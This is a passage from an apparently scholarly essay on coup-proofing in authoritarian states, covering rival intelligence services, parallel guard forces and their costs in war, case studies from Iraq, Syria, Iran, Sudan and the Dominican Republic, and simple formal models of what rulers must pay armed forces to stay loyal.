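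Competition discourages that kind of silence, but it encourages exaggeration. Mehrl and Choulis reason that a secret police force is a danger to the ruler because it works in secret and is hard to supervise. He may dismantle it if he decides that he has few enemies, but he relies on that force to tell him how many he has. Its officers can protect their jobs by finding more enemies. Under Stalin, Soviet secret policemen had to meet arrest quotas regardless of what the people they arrested had done. Rival agencies add to the pressure because each wants to look more useful than the others. A rival could expose an invented plot, but it would probably not challenge the general claim that the country is full of traitors, since that claim supports every agency's budget.

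Services also have reason to keep information from each other, since a chief gains more from a tip if no other service has reported it to the ruler. Evidence of a single plot can then be divided between services. On 30 June 1973, Saddam at first suspected that Kurds had kidnapped the missing men. He decided that Kzar was responsible after combining reports that two of them had gone alone to meetings and that a third had disappeared from Kzar's headquarters.

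Rivalry between intelligence services helps uncover plots only when the services compete to inform one ruler. *Intelligence and Governance in Iraq* (2025), a study based on official records and more than sixty interviews, finds that after the American invasion of 2003 Iraq's services split along sectarian, ethnic and political lines, under pressure from domestic factions and foreign states, and became worse at providing security. Iraq still had several services, but they no longer competed to inform one ruler.

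It is hard to measure how many coups rival services prevent, because when they find a plot early, the only evidence is often the government's word. Coups declined in Iraq and Syria, but both regimes also had parallel armies and loyal kin, so the decline cannot be clearly attributed to rival services. De Bruin found that more coup attempts followed the creation of an intelligence service, which does not suggest that such services deter plotters. The case for rival services therefore depends more on the logic of the market than on counts of plots.

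### What divided services miss

A ruler also has to worry about the population, and services designed to catch plotting officers may be bad at understanding everyone else. In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens calls this the coercive dilemma. She argues that protection against coups requires fragmented services drawn from a narrow group the ruler trusts, while dealing with popular unrest requires a unified service with members and informants throughout society. A ruler cannot have both, so he designs his services for whichever threat seems greater when he takes power.

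Greitens expects fragmented, exclusive services to be more violent, for two reasons. First, they know less, because agents from one region or clan have few contacts elsewhere and rival agencies do not share information. They cannot identify organizers early, so they use violence later and against more people. Second, their agents have fewer social ties to the people they hurt and more to gain from violence, since they compete to show results.

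She tested the argument mainly on three anti-communist regimes in East Asia. The United States pressed all three to reduce abuses, so that pressure alone does not easily explain why they differed.

| Regime | Main services | Coordinating authority | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan under the Chiangs | National Security Bureau | Yes, after 1955 | Thousands killed in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades of authoritarian rule |
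| Philippines under Marcos | National Intelligence and Security Authority, Presidential Security Command, and units in the armed forces, constabulary and defense department | No | Rose steadily |
| South Korea under Park | Korean CIA, Army Security Command, Presidential Security Service, Capitol Garrison Command | No | Higher than under Chun |
| South Korea under Chun | Defense Security Command | Yes | Lower than under Park |

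Taiwan also had far more security personnel for its size, one for every 132 people. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, the dissertation behind the book, gives one for every 492 people in the Philippines in 1976 and one for every 1,120 in the 1980s. Marcos therefore had fewer security personnel relative to the population as violence rose. Greitens warns against reading too much into such ratios, because some personnel work at desks or guard the president. The ratios are also rough. She gives one for every 5,090 people in Saddam's Iraq, but at that rate the country would have needed more than 25 million people to match the 5,000 men of the Military Security Service alone, and it had about 22 million in the late 1990s. She may have left out the military agencies.

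Greitens answers the objection that violence depends on the threat, however the services are organized, by arguing that rulers often misjudge threats and that agencies outlast the dangers they were built for. Stalin purged his officers when Germany was the real danger and there seems to have been no credible plot against him. She also argues that fragmentation tends to lead to more fragmentation, because a ruler who has set his services against each other sees their rivalry as a sign of ambition and divides them further.

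Fragmentation and exclusivity usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which causes the violence. A reviewer quoted on the book's page at Cambridge University Press asks about mixed types, such as services that are fragmented but broadly recruited. North Korea under Kim Jong Il may be a mixed case. Greitens's dissertation cites research that found growing competition among its agencies while their reach into society stayed deep. By 2012 North Korea had one agent or informant for every 40 people and its abuses were among the worst in the world, so knowing a population well evidently does not guarantee restraint.

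### Secret police and repression across countries

Mehrl and Choulis studied the question in a much larger set of countries, recording whether each non-democracy had a secret police force in each year from 1950 to 2018. To count, an agency had to target political opponents, answer directly to the ruler, keep its members and operations secret, specialize in domestic political intelligence, and use violent methods such as torture or indefinite detention. Such agencies existed in about 31 percent of all country-years and in nearly half of those under single-party regimes.

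They compared these records with a score for how well each government respected its people's physical safety, which ranged from about −3.4 to 3.1 in the sample. Governments with a secret police scored 0.35 to 0.49 points lower after adjusting for fixed differences between countries and, in the fullest model, also for wars and coup attempts. So on average, the information a secret police gathers does not seem to replace violence.

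Secret police forces were linked to repression only in their first three years, which fits the idea that a new force has to hurt people before its reputation can frighten them. In regimes with no more than one paramilitary counterweight, secret police made no statistically significant difference to repression. In regimes with two or more, repression was higher where there was a secret police force, and the gap grew with each additional counterweight.

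The second pattern supports Greitens's argument about fragmentation, although Mehrl and Choulis counted rival paramilitary forces rather than rival intelligence services. They call their evidence correlational because a frightened ruler may both create more forces and order more repression. Their results held when they controlled for several kinds of threat, but no set of controls can capture everything a ruler fears.

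Both studies find that rivalry among security forces is associated with more violence against the population, so this is the best-supported finding. There is less evidence for Greitens's further claim that a unified and well-informed service reduces violence. That claim fits Taiwan, but in the larger dataset a secret police without rivals was not associated with either more or less repression. Mehrl and Choulis did not measure whom the services recruited, so the claim about exclusivity still depends on Greitens's cases.

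### Files on citizens and their property

These services keep records on civilians as well as soldiers. Quinlivan notes that Iraq's government gave completed forms from the 1987 census to local security offices and told them to maintain the forms as a regular source of information. Saudi Arabia's General Directorate of Intelligence compiled extensive computer records on citizens and foreign workers, and could hold suspects for long periods without charge. According to Mehrl and Choulis, the secret police in communist Romania recruited some informants by fabricating charges against them and dropping the charges once they agreed to cooperate. An officer with such files and powers could fabricate charges against a merchant and drop them in exchange for a share of his business, but none of these examples shows officers using the files to take property.

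## What divided forces cost in war

The Soviet Union sent Syria several hundred new T-62 tanks shortly before Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. The regime gave them to the 1st and 3rd Divisions and the Republican Guard, which waited behind the three infantry divisions that opened the attack. The infantry had surprise and a carefully scripted plan on its side but none of the T-62s, the country's best equipment. The units behind it used the tanks later, in desperate attempts to break through. Egypt received T-62s at about the same time and put them in the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal first.

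Quinlivan uses the comparison to argue that a state organized to prevent coups has less usable military power than its tanks and divisions suggest.

### Weapons and reserves near the palace

Quinlivan describes three ways a parallel military affects a state's power against foreign enemies. The parallel force monopolizes key capabilities, makes up most of the operational reserve (the troops a commander holds back for the decisive moment), and gets new weapons before the frontline troops do.

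Syria and Iraq both put their special forces into parallel units, and Iraq increasingly relied on the Republican Guard for offensives. This arrangement can work when commanders the ruler trusts have time to plan, but it works badly when a battle moves faster than information can pass between two chains of command. General Nizar al-Khazraji, Iraq's chief of staff in 1990, later said that the Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

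The reserve suffers because regular divisions sit on the borders and along invasion routes, which leaves only the guard free to move. Syria had no headquarters to command its guard units together. In 1973 it sent the Republican Guard into battle on the Golan Heights as a single brigade, while the rest of its army fought in divisions. On the third day of the war, two battalions attacked on their own and seem to have lost much of the Guard's T-62 tanks. The Israelis rated the battalions' performance "very mediocre".

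Syria meant to use its best tanks to exploit a breakthrough, which is a normal reason to keep a reserve, so a commander with no fear of a coup might also have held them back. Egypt's choice shows that Syria had an alternative, but two armies on different fronts are weak evidence about motive. The effects are not inevitable either. Saudi Arabia gives its frontline troops the best equipment it has, and Iraq created corps headquarters within the Republican Guard so that the reserve could fight as one formation. The losses come when guard units have to be combined with other forces. Quinlivan thinks the units may be very good individually, because their soldiers are better paid, serve longer and train more.

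### How rulers treat their officers

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) compares how rulers manage promotion, training, command and information in their armies. A ruler who wants to win wars promotes competent officers, makes units train hard and together, lets field commanders make decisions, and encourages them to share what they know. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to do the reverse, because officers who can coordinate several brigades against a foreign army can also coordinate them against him.

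The dissertation *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011) judges an army by whether its units hold together, have mastered basic tactics, and can carry out complex operations that need initiative and coordination. It does not use victory as a measure, because an army can fight well and lose, as Germany's did in both world wars, or fight badly and win, as the Soviet Union's did against Finland in 1940. It applies the three tests to the major ground battles of two wars, leaving out battles in which outside powers played a large part.

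| Force | Ruler's practices | Performance in battle |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam | Suited to conventional war | Consistently effective |
| South Vietnam, most units | Suited to preventing coups | Poor |
| South Vietnam, 1st Division | Mixed, or suited to war | Almost the same as North Vietnamese units |
| Iran, units inherited from the Shah, early in the war with Iraq | Slightly better training than other Iranian units | Noticeably better tactics than the revolutionary forces |
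| Iran, from about 1982 | Suited to preventing coups | Motivated, but with little tactical skill |
| Iraq, until about 1986 | Suited to preventing coups | Poor, leading to a bloody stalemate |
| Iraq, Republican Guard after 1986 | Close to those suited to war | Quick victories that ended the war in 1988 |

The strongest part of this evidence is the differences within countries. South Vietnam's 1st Division had the same government, culture and American ally as the divisions that fought badly. Iraq's Guard improved within about two years, too fast for a change in national wealth or culture to explain it. But the ruler chose which units to favor, which weakens these comparisons. The Guard also got better recruits than the army, which probably accounts for some of its improvement.

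The Iraqi case also shows that a country can have rival forces and still field some excellent units, provided that the ruler tolerates a guard that fights well. In 1986 Saddam stopped handicapping the Guard but kept it separate from the army and the Popular Army, a party militia that numbered perhaps 650,000 at some point in the war and often collapsed when Iran attacked it. He tolerated a capable Guard only for a while. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, links Iraq's poor showing in 1991 and 2003 to his return to the old practices after his view of the threats changed.

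Quinlivan includes technical expertise among the elements of coup-proofing, since a trained officer can see how hard a coup would be. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, disagrees, arguing that rulers who fear coups often hinder expertise because it makes officers more dangerous. They may have different skills in mind. A staff college can teach an officer how much force an operation needs, but he learns to combine that force only in large exercises with other units, which frightened rulers restrict.

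### Casualties, victories and distance

Case studies cannot show how large the penalty is on average. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared each side's coup-proofing with its opponent's. They found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each one it killed. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, explains that the study used this ratio to measure military effectiveness.

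Talmadge distrusts casualty figures. An army can have few dead because it is skilled or because it ran away, and many dead because its generals repeat their mistakes or because its soldiers refuse to give up. A ratio of losses avoids part of this problem by including enemy losses, but it still misses soldiers who surrender. In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge used the outcome of the war instead. They found that states that coup-proofed were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. Both measures, though imperfect, link coup-proofing to worse performance in war. Both studies treat coup-proofing as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the worse performance comes from dividing forces and how much from promoting loyal but incompetent officers.

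*Capital gains* (2026) starts from the idea that government troops fight worse the farther they are from the capital, and argues that this penalty changes as a ruler counterbalances more. Quinlivan's account suggests that the penalty would grow, since the best soldiers and newest weapons stay near the palace.

Rulers may accept these losses because defeat abroad threatens them less than a coup at home. Sudduth cites research in which leaders of coup-proofed regimes faced few domestic consequences after losing a war. After Saddam's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, for example, parts of his regular army rebelled near Basra and the revolt spread north for six days, but Baghdad stayed quiet. At least two Republican Guard brigades were there, coalition aircraft do not seem to have targeted them, and the police and security services had remained at their posts. Dividing his forces had weakened Iraq at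 the front, but it helped keep Saddam in power.

Brown and colleagues argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have weakened their armies by coup-proofing compensate with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they face foreign threats. Data for 1970 to 2001 support this argument. Missile forces also appeal to these leaders because their crews cannot easily seize the seat of government.

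### Can a foreign threat make an army loyal?

If a strong enemy made officers more loyal, a ruler in danger of invasion could stop weakening his army just when he needed it. McMahon and Slantchev built a model in which this happens. A ruler gives a general troops and weapons of strength *m*. The general's competence is θ, and he beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability

θ*m* / (θ*m* + *x*).

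The ruler's own defenses have strength 1. The outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, has strength *T*. The general's payoff is *b* under the current ruler, 1 if he becomes ruler, and 0 if he is beaten. A coup lowers his payoff by *c* whatever happens.

A loyal general has to win once, against the outside threat. A general who stages a coup has to win twice, first against the ruler and then against the same threat. Write *P*₁ for his chance of beating the ruler and *P*ₜ for his chance of beating the threat. He stays loyal when

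*P*ₜ(*P*₁ − *b*) ≤ *c*.

A larger threat lowers *P*ₜ, which makes the left side smaller. In the table's example, which uses invented numbers (*m* = 3, θ = 1, *b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1), a coup would succeed 75 percent of the time.

| Strength of the threat | Chance of beating it | General's payoff from loyalty | General's payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
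| 9 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Facing a threat of 9, the general would probably lose the presidency soon after seizing it, so a coup is no longer worthwhile.

The risk of a coup returns when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler expects a threat of 9 and provides an army of 3, but the general knows the real threat is only 1. The general then stages a coup. If the ruler instead provides an army of 1.3 to guard against a coup, the general stays loyal whether the threat is 1 or 9, but his chance of beating a threat of 9 falls from 25 percent to about 13 percent. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, causes disloyalty.

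They also deny that rulers gain by appointing incompetent generals. Competence and resources enter the formula only as a product, so a skilled general with a small army is as dangerous as an unskilled one with a large army, and he costs less. This argument assumes that a ruler can offset a general's skill by cutting his budget. But a budget cut does not remove the ability of Talmadge's officers to get other units to act with them.

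In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states because, they argue, war closes off opportunities to plot. Iraq suggests that rulers are slow to take advantage of this lower risk. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 but did not change how he ran the Guard until 1986, several years after he could see how badly his army was fighting.

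McMahon and Slantchev assume that the general gets nothing if the outside threat wins. Jack Paine changes this assumption in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. He argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime because the new rulers need one, so its officers can let a rebellion or popular uprising succeed and keep their posts. In the example above, loyalty against a threat of 9 is worth 0.10 to the general. If he expects more than that from the winners, he should stand aside, even though he would never have staged a coup. In Paine's account, a competent army fights hard for the ruler only against radical movements that threaten the regime's entire elite.

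The two models therefore suit different enemies. A foreign invader or a revolutionary movement that would shoot the officers can make them loyal. A movement that offers to keep them on makes a strong army less reliable and gives the ruler a reason to prefer guards who would lose everything if he fell.

### Iran's two militaries

Iran has had a regular army, the Artesh, and a parallel military, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, since the 1979 revolution. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, describes their rivalry as partly deliberate, since the regime prefers parallel institutions that keep each other in check. According to Talmadge, Iran's leaders never integrated the two during the war with Iraq. They credited the revolutionary forces with early successes that owed more to the regular units, and then mistakenly relied on the revolutionary forces.

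The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 tested the same arrangement against much stronger enemies. *Constrained Shield* (Little 2026) gives the fullest comparison of Iran's two forces. Little writes as one of Iran's opponents, since he is a colonel at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign. The Artesh is the larger force, with about 420,000 personnel, and it defends the country's territory, airspace and waters with mostly old equipment. The Guards control the ballistic missiles, the foreign operations of the Quds Force and the Basij militia, and they have privileged access to weapons and money. Since 2007 the Guards' navy has been responsible for the Persian Gulf, and the regular navy for the Gulf of Oman and the Caspian.

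Iran had already lost about 120 air-defense systems, a third of its total, in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Analysts whom Little cites blamed Russian, Chinese and Iranian equipment that worked poorly together. The 2026 campaign destroyed many more systems, sank or damaged much of the regular navy's surface fleet and cratered army airfields. The Guards' missiles, drones and small boats survived better, and Iran used them against shipping, energy plants and all six Gulf monarchies.

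This record fits two of Quinlivan's effects, since the trusted force held the key capabilities and had first claim on money. It is much weaker evidence on whether division lost Iran the air war. The United States and Israel could probably have broken Iran's air defense under any command, and weapons hidden in many places survive bombing better than frigates do, whichever force owns them. The Guards did not always fight well, either. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, judged their performance in June 2025 poor and linked it to the low value the regime put on merit.

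Iran also had some protection against the problem of two chains of command. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a joint combat headquarters, Khatam al-Anbiya, and Star-Telegram's *How Iran's Other Army Is Fighting the War* found that the regular army had taken a steadily larger part in the fighting over the first two months. Little warns that a divided structure can slow decisions and create rivalry over resources, but he cites no battle that Iran lost for these reasons. A commentator for Middle East Eye thought Iran was harder to paralyse than many had expected but could not stop a first-rate air campaign, which seems a fair description of how having two militaries affected Iran in the war.

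The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, to whom both militaries answered. The Artesh (the regular army) and the Guards did not turn on each other. According to Little, the Guards gained influence because Khamenei was no longer there to balance the system and the Artesh was now even weaker.

### Rebellions and the fall of Asad

Most rulers who divide their forces are more likely to face a rebellion than American bombing. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that having more counterweights significantly raised African states' risk of civil conflict. He reasons that leaders who fear coups accept a less effective army, and with it a greater danger of rebellion. Powell (2017) narrows the claim. Among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavily coup-proofed ones were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, and no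 more likely when it was low. The guard may be able to fight rebels, but a ruler who expects a coup does not dare send it away from the capital.

Syria had both problems. Bashar al-Asad inherited the Republican Guard, the rival intelligence services and the 4th Armored Division from his father, Hafez. Bashar's brother Maher led the division, which had grown out of Rifaat's old Defense Companies. These forces held Damascus through more than a decade of civil war. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the northwest. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December they entered Damascus, where no guard force made a serious stand, and Asad fled to Russia.

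Divided forces cannot be the main reason for this collapse, because Syria's forces were just as divided when the regime survived the earlier years of the war. The regime's support had since weakened. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Asad. Inflation had left soldiers' pay worth very little. Asad ordered a 50 percent raise for career soldiers on 4 December, four days before he fled.

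The collapse shows a limit to counterbalancing. Syria's guardsmen had at least as much to lose in 2024 as guards who face a coup, but they could take off their uniforms and go home, or cross into Iraq. Once other units had done so, fighting on meant dying for a regime that was already finished. Paine's model only partly fits. The rebels reassured Alawites and other minorities as they advanced, which made it easier to stop fighting. But Syria's army was not a competent force that expected to survive the change of regime, and the new government dissolved it.

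### Coups that become civil wars

Counterweights stop coups mostly by fighting back, and the fighting can last. De Bruin found that a coup attempt against a ruler with counterweights is more likely to escalate into civil war. The ruler removes some of the risk of losing office but creates another risk that falls mainly on other people. When nobody resists a coup, the president goes into exile and most citizens are not directly involved, but when two forces of similar strength contest the capital, they fight among people's houses.

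She compares two episodes in the Dominican Republic. In September 1963 the armed forces removed Juan Bosch, an elected president, after seven months in office. One of the coup's leaders, Elías Wessin y Wessin, commanded an armored training center at the San Isidro air base, with its own tanks and infantry outside the army's control. No significant force defended Bosch, and the coup was almost bloodless.

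In April 1965 other officers rebelled against the government that had followed, to bring Bosch back. They took the palace within a day. This time Wessin opposed the coup. His tanks advanced on the capital, Santo Domingo, and the air force bombed it, while the rebels handed out army weapons to thousands of civilians. The United States landed marines on 28 April and eventually sent more than 20,000 troops. About 3,000 people died.

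Wessin's force existed on both occasions, so its existence alone did not determine whether there was a quiet coup or a war. The outcome depended on Wessin, who joined the plotters the first time and fought them the second. When a ruler creates a separate force, both the ruler and everyone living between the barracks and the palace depend on which side its commander chooses.

Rulers and armies often try to end such a division by absorbing the second force, and the attempt can start the fighting. The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran largely outside the army's command. Russia had used it for wars abroad, and there is little sign that Putin meant it as protection against a coup. In June 2023 the defense ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. On 24 June Prigozhin's men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don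 and sent a column toward Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few soldiers tried to stop them. The column turned back about 200 kilometers from the capital after Belarus's president arranged a deal. Russia escaped a longer conflict mainly because Prigozhin gave up within a day. He died in a plane crash two months later.

### Sudan

In Sudan, the whole sequence played out, from a ruler who wanted protection to a war that ruined property owners in his capital. Omar al-Bashir took power in a 1989 coup and had good reason to expect another. In November 2012 his government arrested a former intelligence chief and several officers over an alleged plot. He also faced rebels in Darfur and in the south of the country. His regular army fought poorly there, and many of its soldiers came from the same regions as the rebels.

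Bashir's answer to both problems was the Rapid Support Forces, or RSF. The government created it in 2013 from the Janjaweed, Arab militias that it had armed to fight the Darfur rebellion a decade earlier. Its commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti, whom Bashir reportedly called "my protector". The RSF answered first to the intelligence service and, from 2017, to Bashir himself. Its men came mostly from Darfur and had few ties to the officers and families who had long run the state from Khartoum. This suited Bashir, who feared those officers.

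Hemedti, whose RSF was meant to protect Bashir, soon had money of his own. In late 2017 the RSF captured Musa Hilal, a rival militia leader, and took control of the gold mines at Jebel Amer in Darfur. Hemedti's family also owned a company that traded in gold. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates paid for Sudanese fighters in Yemen, many of them from the RSF. In 2019 Hemedti said that his force had put more than $1 billion into Sudan's central bank. Because the RSF had its own income, Bashir could no longer weaken it by cutting its budget.

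Protests against Bashir began in December 2018, and by April 2019 a huge crowd was camping outside the army's headquarters. On 11 April the heads of the army, the RSF and the intelligence service removed him together. Each of his forces could have resisted the others, as in Damascus in 1984, but none would have gained by saving him. Paine's reasoning fits this case better than Syria, because the protesters wanted a civilian government but had no armed force to replace the army or the RSF, so both commanders could expect to outlast Bashir.

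They survived him as partners, with General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army as head of the ruling council and Hemedti as his deputy. In June 2019 security forces led by the RSF killed more than 100 protesters in Khartoum. In October 2021 the two generals overthrew the civilians with whom they had agreed to share power. But there were now two armies in the capital and no president above them. An agreement of December 2022 to restore civilian rule required the RSF to join the regular army. The army wanted this done in about two years and the RSF in ten, and they also disagreed about who would command in the meantime. Integration would end Hemedti's independent power, while a ten-year delay would let him keep growing as a rival to Burhan.

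War began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The RSF already had bases across the city and men at its most important sites, because Bashir had needed a counterweight to the army close to the palace. The army's aircraft, tanks and artillery could hit RSF positions but could not easily clear infantry out of residential streets, and the RSF held much of the capital for nearly two years.

RSF fighters drove families out of their houses and lived in them. They took cars, gold and furniture, which traders sold in what Sudanese called "Dagalo markets". Looters broke into banks and stripped factories of machinery and stock. Civilians and some army soldiers also looted. When the RSF took the farming state of Gezira in December 2023, looters emptied a World Food Programme warehouse that held enough food to feed nearly 1.5 million people for a month. Title deeds, bank accounts and friends in the government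 gave owners little protection.

Nobody has a complete count of what was stolen. The best available figures measure the wider economic damage, from bombing and displacement as well as looting. Early in the war, in 2023, economists at the International Food Policy Research Institute used a simulation to estimate that it would cost the economy $15 billion by the end of that year, or 48 percent of its output, with industry and services hit hardest. The World Bank later put the fall in output at 29 percent for 2023 and a further 13.5 percent for 2024. Even the World Bank's lower estimate is far more than Sudan could have spent on a guard.

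The army recaptured Khartoum in the spring of 2025, and the RSF took el-Fasher, the army's last large stronghold in Darfur, that October. The center of the war then moved to Kordofan, the region between Khartoum and Darfur. allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline April-June 2026* (2026) describes 18 months of siege-like conditions in El Obeid, the main city in northern Kordofan, with drone strikes, water shortages and reports of summary executions. In July 2026 the army began an offensive that broke the siege. Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026) reports that by 17 November the army was about 60 kilometers from al-Nuhud, one of the RSF's most important bases in West Kordofan, and that about 14 million people had been driven from their homes.

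The army now has the advantage, but perhaps not a decisive one. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) describes its advance in the west as slow and reports that the RSF is gaining ground in the southeast. More encouragingly for the army, *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (ABC News, 2026) reports that RSF commanders have begun to defect. To get this far, Burhan has relied on former Darfur rebels, Islamist brigades and local militias, many with their own commanders, and he will have to decide what to do with these forces if he wins.

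## Why each force must be paid

When Sudan's army-backed government formed a new cabinet in 2025, the former Darfur rebels on Burhan's side insisted on keeping the ministries of finance and minerals in return for fighting. A ruler with several armed forces faces such demands from all of them, because each could try to take power or help someone else take it. He therefore has to make sure that each force gains more from staying loyal than it would from a coup.

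### The price of loyalty

Suppose that a force would succeed in a coup with probability *p*. It would gain *V* if it won and lose *L* if it failed, so on average an attempt is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This amount is the loyalty payment, the smallest rent that makes the force better off staying loyal. If it is zero or negative, the force has no reason to attempt a coup even without a rent.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the loss is 50. A single army with a 60 percent chance of success can expect to gain 60 and lose 20, so the ruler has to pay it 40. If he splits the army into three forces, the total he must pay depends on how much the split lowers each force's chance of success.

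| Arrangement | Each force's chance of success | Payment to each force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One army | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Three forces | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| Three forces | 42% | 13 | 39 |
| Three forces | 40% | 10 | 30 |
| Three forces | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the army therefore saves money only if each force ends up with less than about a 42 percent chance of taking the capital. If each still had a 50 percent chance, the ruler would pay nearly twice as much as before. The break-even chance is about 47 percent for two forces and 39 percent for five, so a ruler who keeps adding forces has to make each one weaker.

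The ruler can also pay less by increasing what a force would lose if its coup failed. If the single army stood to lose 100 instead of 50, its payment would fall from 40 to 20. Guardsmen whom the rest of the country hates may also need less pay, since they could not expect to hold power for long. But a ruler who relies on this may misjudge his guard, as Bazoum did in Niger.

### What the formula leaves out

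Separate forces need their own barracks and headquarters, and their own tanks if Quinlivan is right about parallel militaries. In the illustration, having three forces with a 40 percent chance each saves the ruler 10 in total. If duplicated equipment costs 5 for each of the two extra forces, he saves nothing.

Soldiers also compare their pay with that of other forces. Suppose a guard near the palace has a 50 percent chance of carrying out a successful coup and needs 25 to stay loyal, while two forces farther away need only 10 each. The ruler should be able to buy the loyalty of all three for 45, but if the outlying forces demand what the guard gets, he has to pay 75. If he refuses, he may provoke the resentment that De Bruin describes.

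The formula also assumes that each force plots alone. Suppose each of the three forces has a 40 percent chance of succeeding alone, but any two have a 70 percent chance together. They would share the prize of 100 if they succeeded and lose 50 each if they failed, so a joint attempt is worth 40 to the pair. The ruler now has to pay every pair 40, which means 20 for each force and 60 in all, more than the single army cost him. If all three were certain to succeed together, he would have to pay them 100, the whole value of power.

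The forces did act together in Sudan in 2019 and in Niger in 2023. But commanders may doubt that their partners will share the gains, and the war between Burhan and Hemedti suggests they are right to. Their mistrust saves the ruler money, so he has a reason to encourage it.

Division can also make power less valuable, because whoever seizes it has to pay the other forces in turn. If that lowered the prize from 100 to 80, three forces, each with a 50 percent chance of seizing power, would need 15 each rather than 25. The total would still be 45, slightly more than the cost of one army.

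### How much a soldier has to earn

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, work out what an elite must pay its soldiers when a coup would change their income for good. In their model, a rich elite uses an army to hold down a poorer majority that would otherwise vote to tax it. If the soldiers stage a coup and win, they rule permanently and pay themselves as much as taxes can raise, an income of *m* each per year. If they lose, a democracy takes over and disbands the army, and they live on a civilian's income, *a*. They forfeit their wage in the year of the attempt. With *p* as the chance of success and δ as the value today of a dollar next year, the lowest wage that prevents a coup is

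*w* = δ[*pm* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose a civilian lives on 2, a soldier would earn 10 under military rule, a coup has a 50 percent chance of success and δ is 0.9. The elite then has to pay each soldier 5.4. These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples from this model. Economists call this pay an efficiency wage, meaning pay above the market rate that gives an employee something to lose by misbehaving.

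Firing soldiers saves little money unless it also makes the army less able to take power. If the elite halved the army and the chance of a coup stayed the same, half as many men would share the spoils, so each could hope for 20 instead of 10. The wage would rise to 9.9, and the total wage bill would fall by only 8 percent.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, model governments that know a strong army may turn on them. A ruler who can commit to paying high wages in the future builds a strong army and pays it. If he cannot, he keeps the army too small to threaten him. Sabaté, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán (2017), in *Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy*, describe this small force as a "tin pot" army, which obeys because it is weak but would be of little use in a war.

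The elite in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has two other options. It can do without an army and accept democracy, or it can keep an army, pay it no rent and risk a coup. The last option is never worthwhile in the basic version, but it can be if soldiers get a chance to seize power only in some years, because the elite saves on wages in the meantime. Greater inequality makes the elite more willing to pay the army, because a democracy would tax the elite more heavily. Property owners in the model therefore pay soldiers to protect them from voters, at the risk that the soldiers will take power and tax them.

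### Why soldiers doubt a ruler's promises

Paying soldiers every year spreads the cost, but it works only if they believe they will be paid next year. A ruler needs a force most when he is in danger. Once the danger has passed, he may want to cut its budget or disband it, and no court will make him pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues show how expensive this doubt can be. Suppose a new democracy inherits the soldiers in the example above, and everyone knows it will disband them next year. A successful coup would give each soldier 8 a year more than a civilian gets, permanently, starting next year. That is worth 72 today, so an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth 36. To prevent it, the government would have to pay each soldier 36 at once, but even a junta that taxed as heavily as it could would raise only 10 per soldier per year. The soldiers therefore attempt a coup, although both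 sides would prefer a deal in which the soldiers kept good salaries for years. The government could afford to prevent the attempt only if the coup's chance of success were below about 14 percent.

A foreign enemy can make the promise believable, because the government will keep needing its army. If the foreign threat has only a 2 percent chance of ending each year, the necessary wage in this example falls from 36 to about 9.2, which the government can just afford. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, an enemy instead makes power less worth seizing.

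A ruler who divides his forces makes his promises to each force less believable, because he can do without any one of the forces. Zerba (2019), in *Civil-Military Relations in Authoritarian Regimes*, treats an army's loyalty as a long-term contract and coup-proofing as a way for the ruler to default on it. The default protects him for now but damages his reputation, and the officers may remember it when a crisis forces them to choose whether to defend, desert or replace him. Bazoum's cuts to his guard before Tchiani's coup were a default of this kind.

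In an extreme case from AD 193, the guards of the Roman emperor Pertinax, who had refused them a raise, killed him and auctioned the throne. The historian Cassius Dio, quoted in *Coup-proofing, reconstruction, and resource allocation in fragile and post-conflict countries* (Binetti 2021), wrote that two candidates bid against each other up to 20,000 sesterces per soldier. Didius Julianus won and ruled for about nine weeks. The guards did not save him when a rival general marched on the city.

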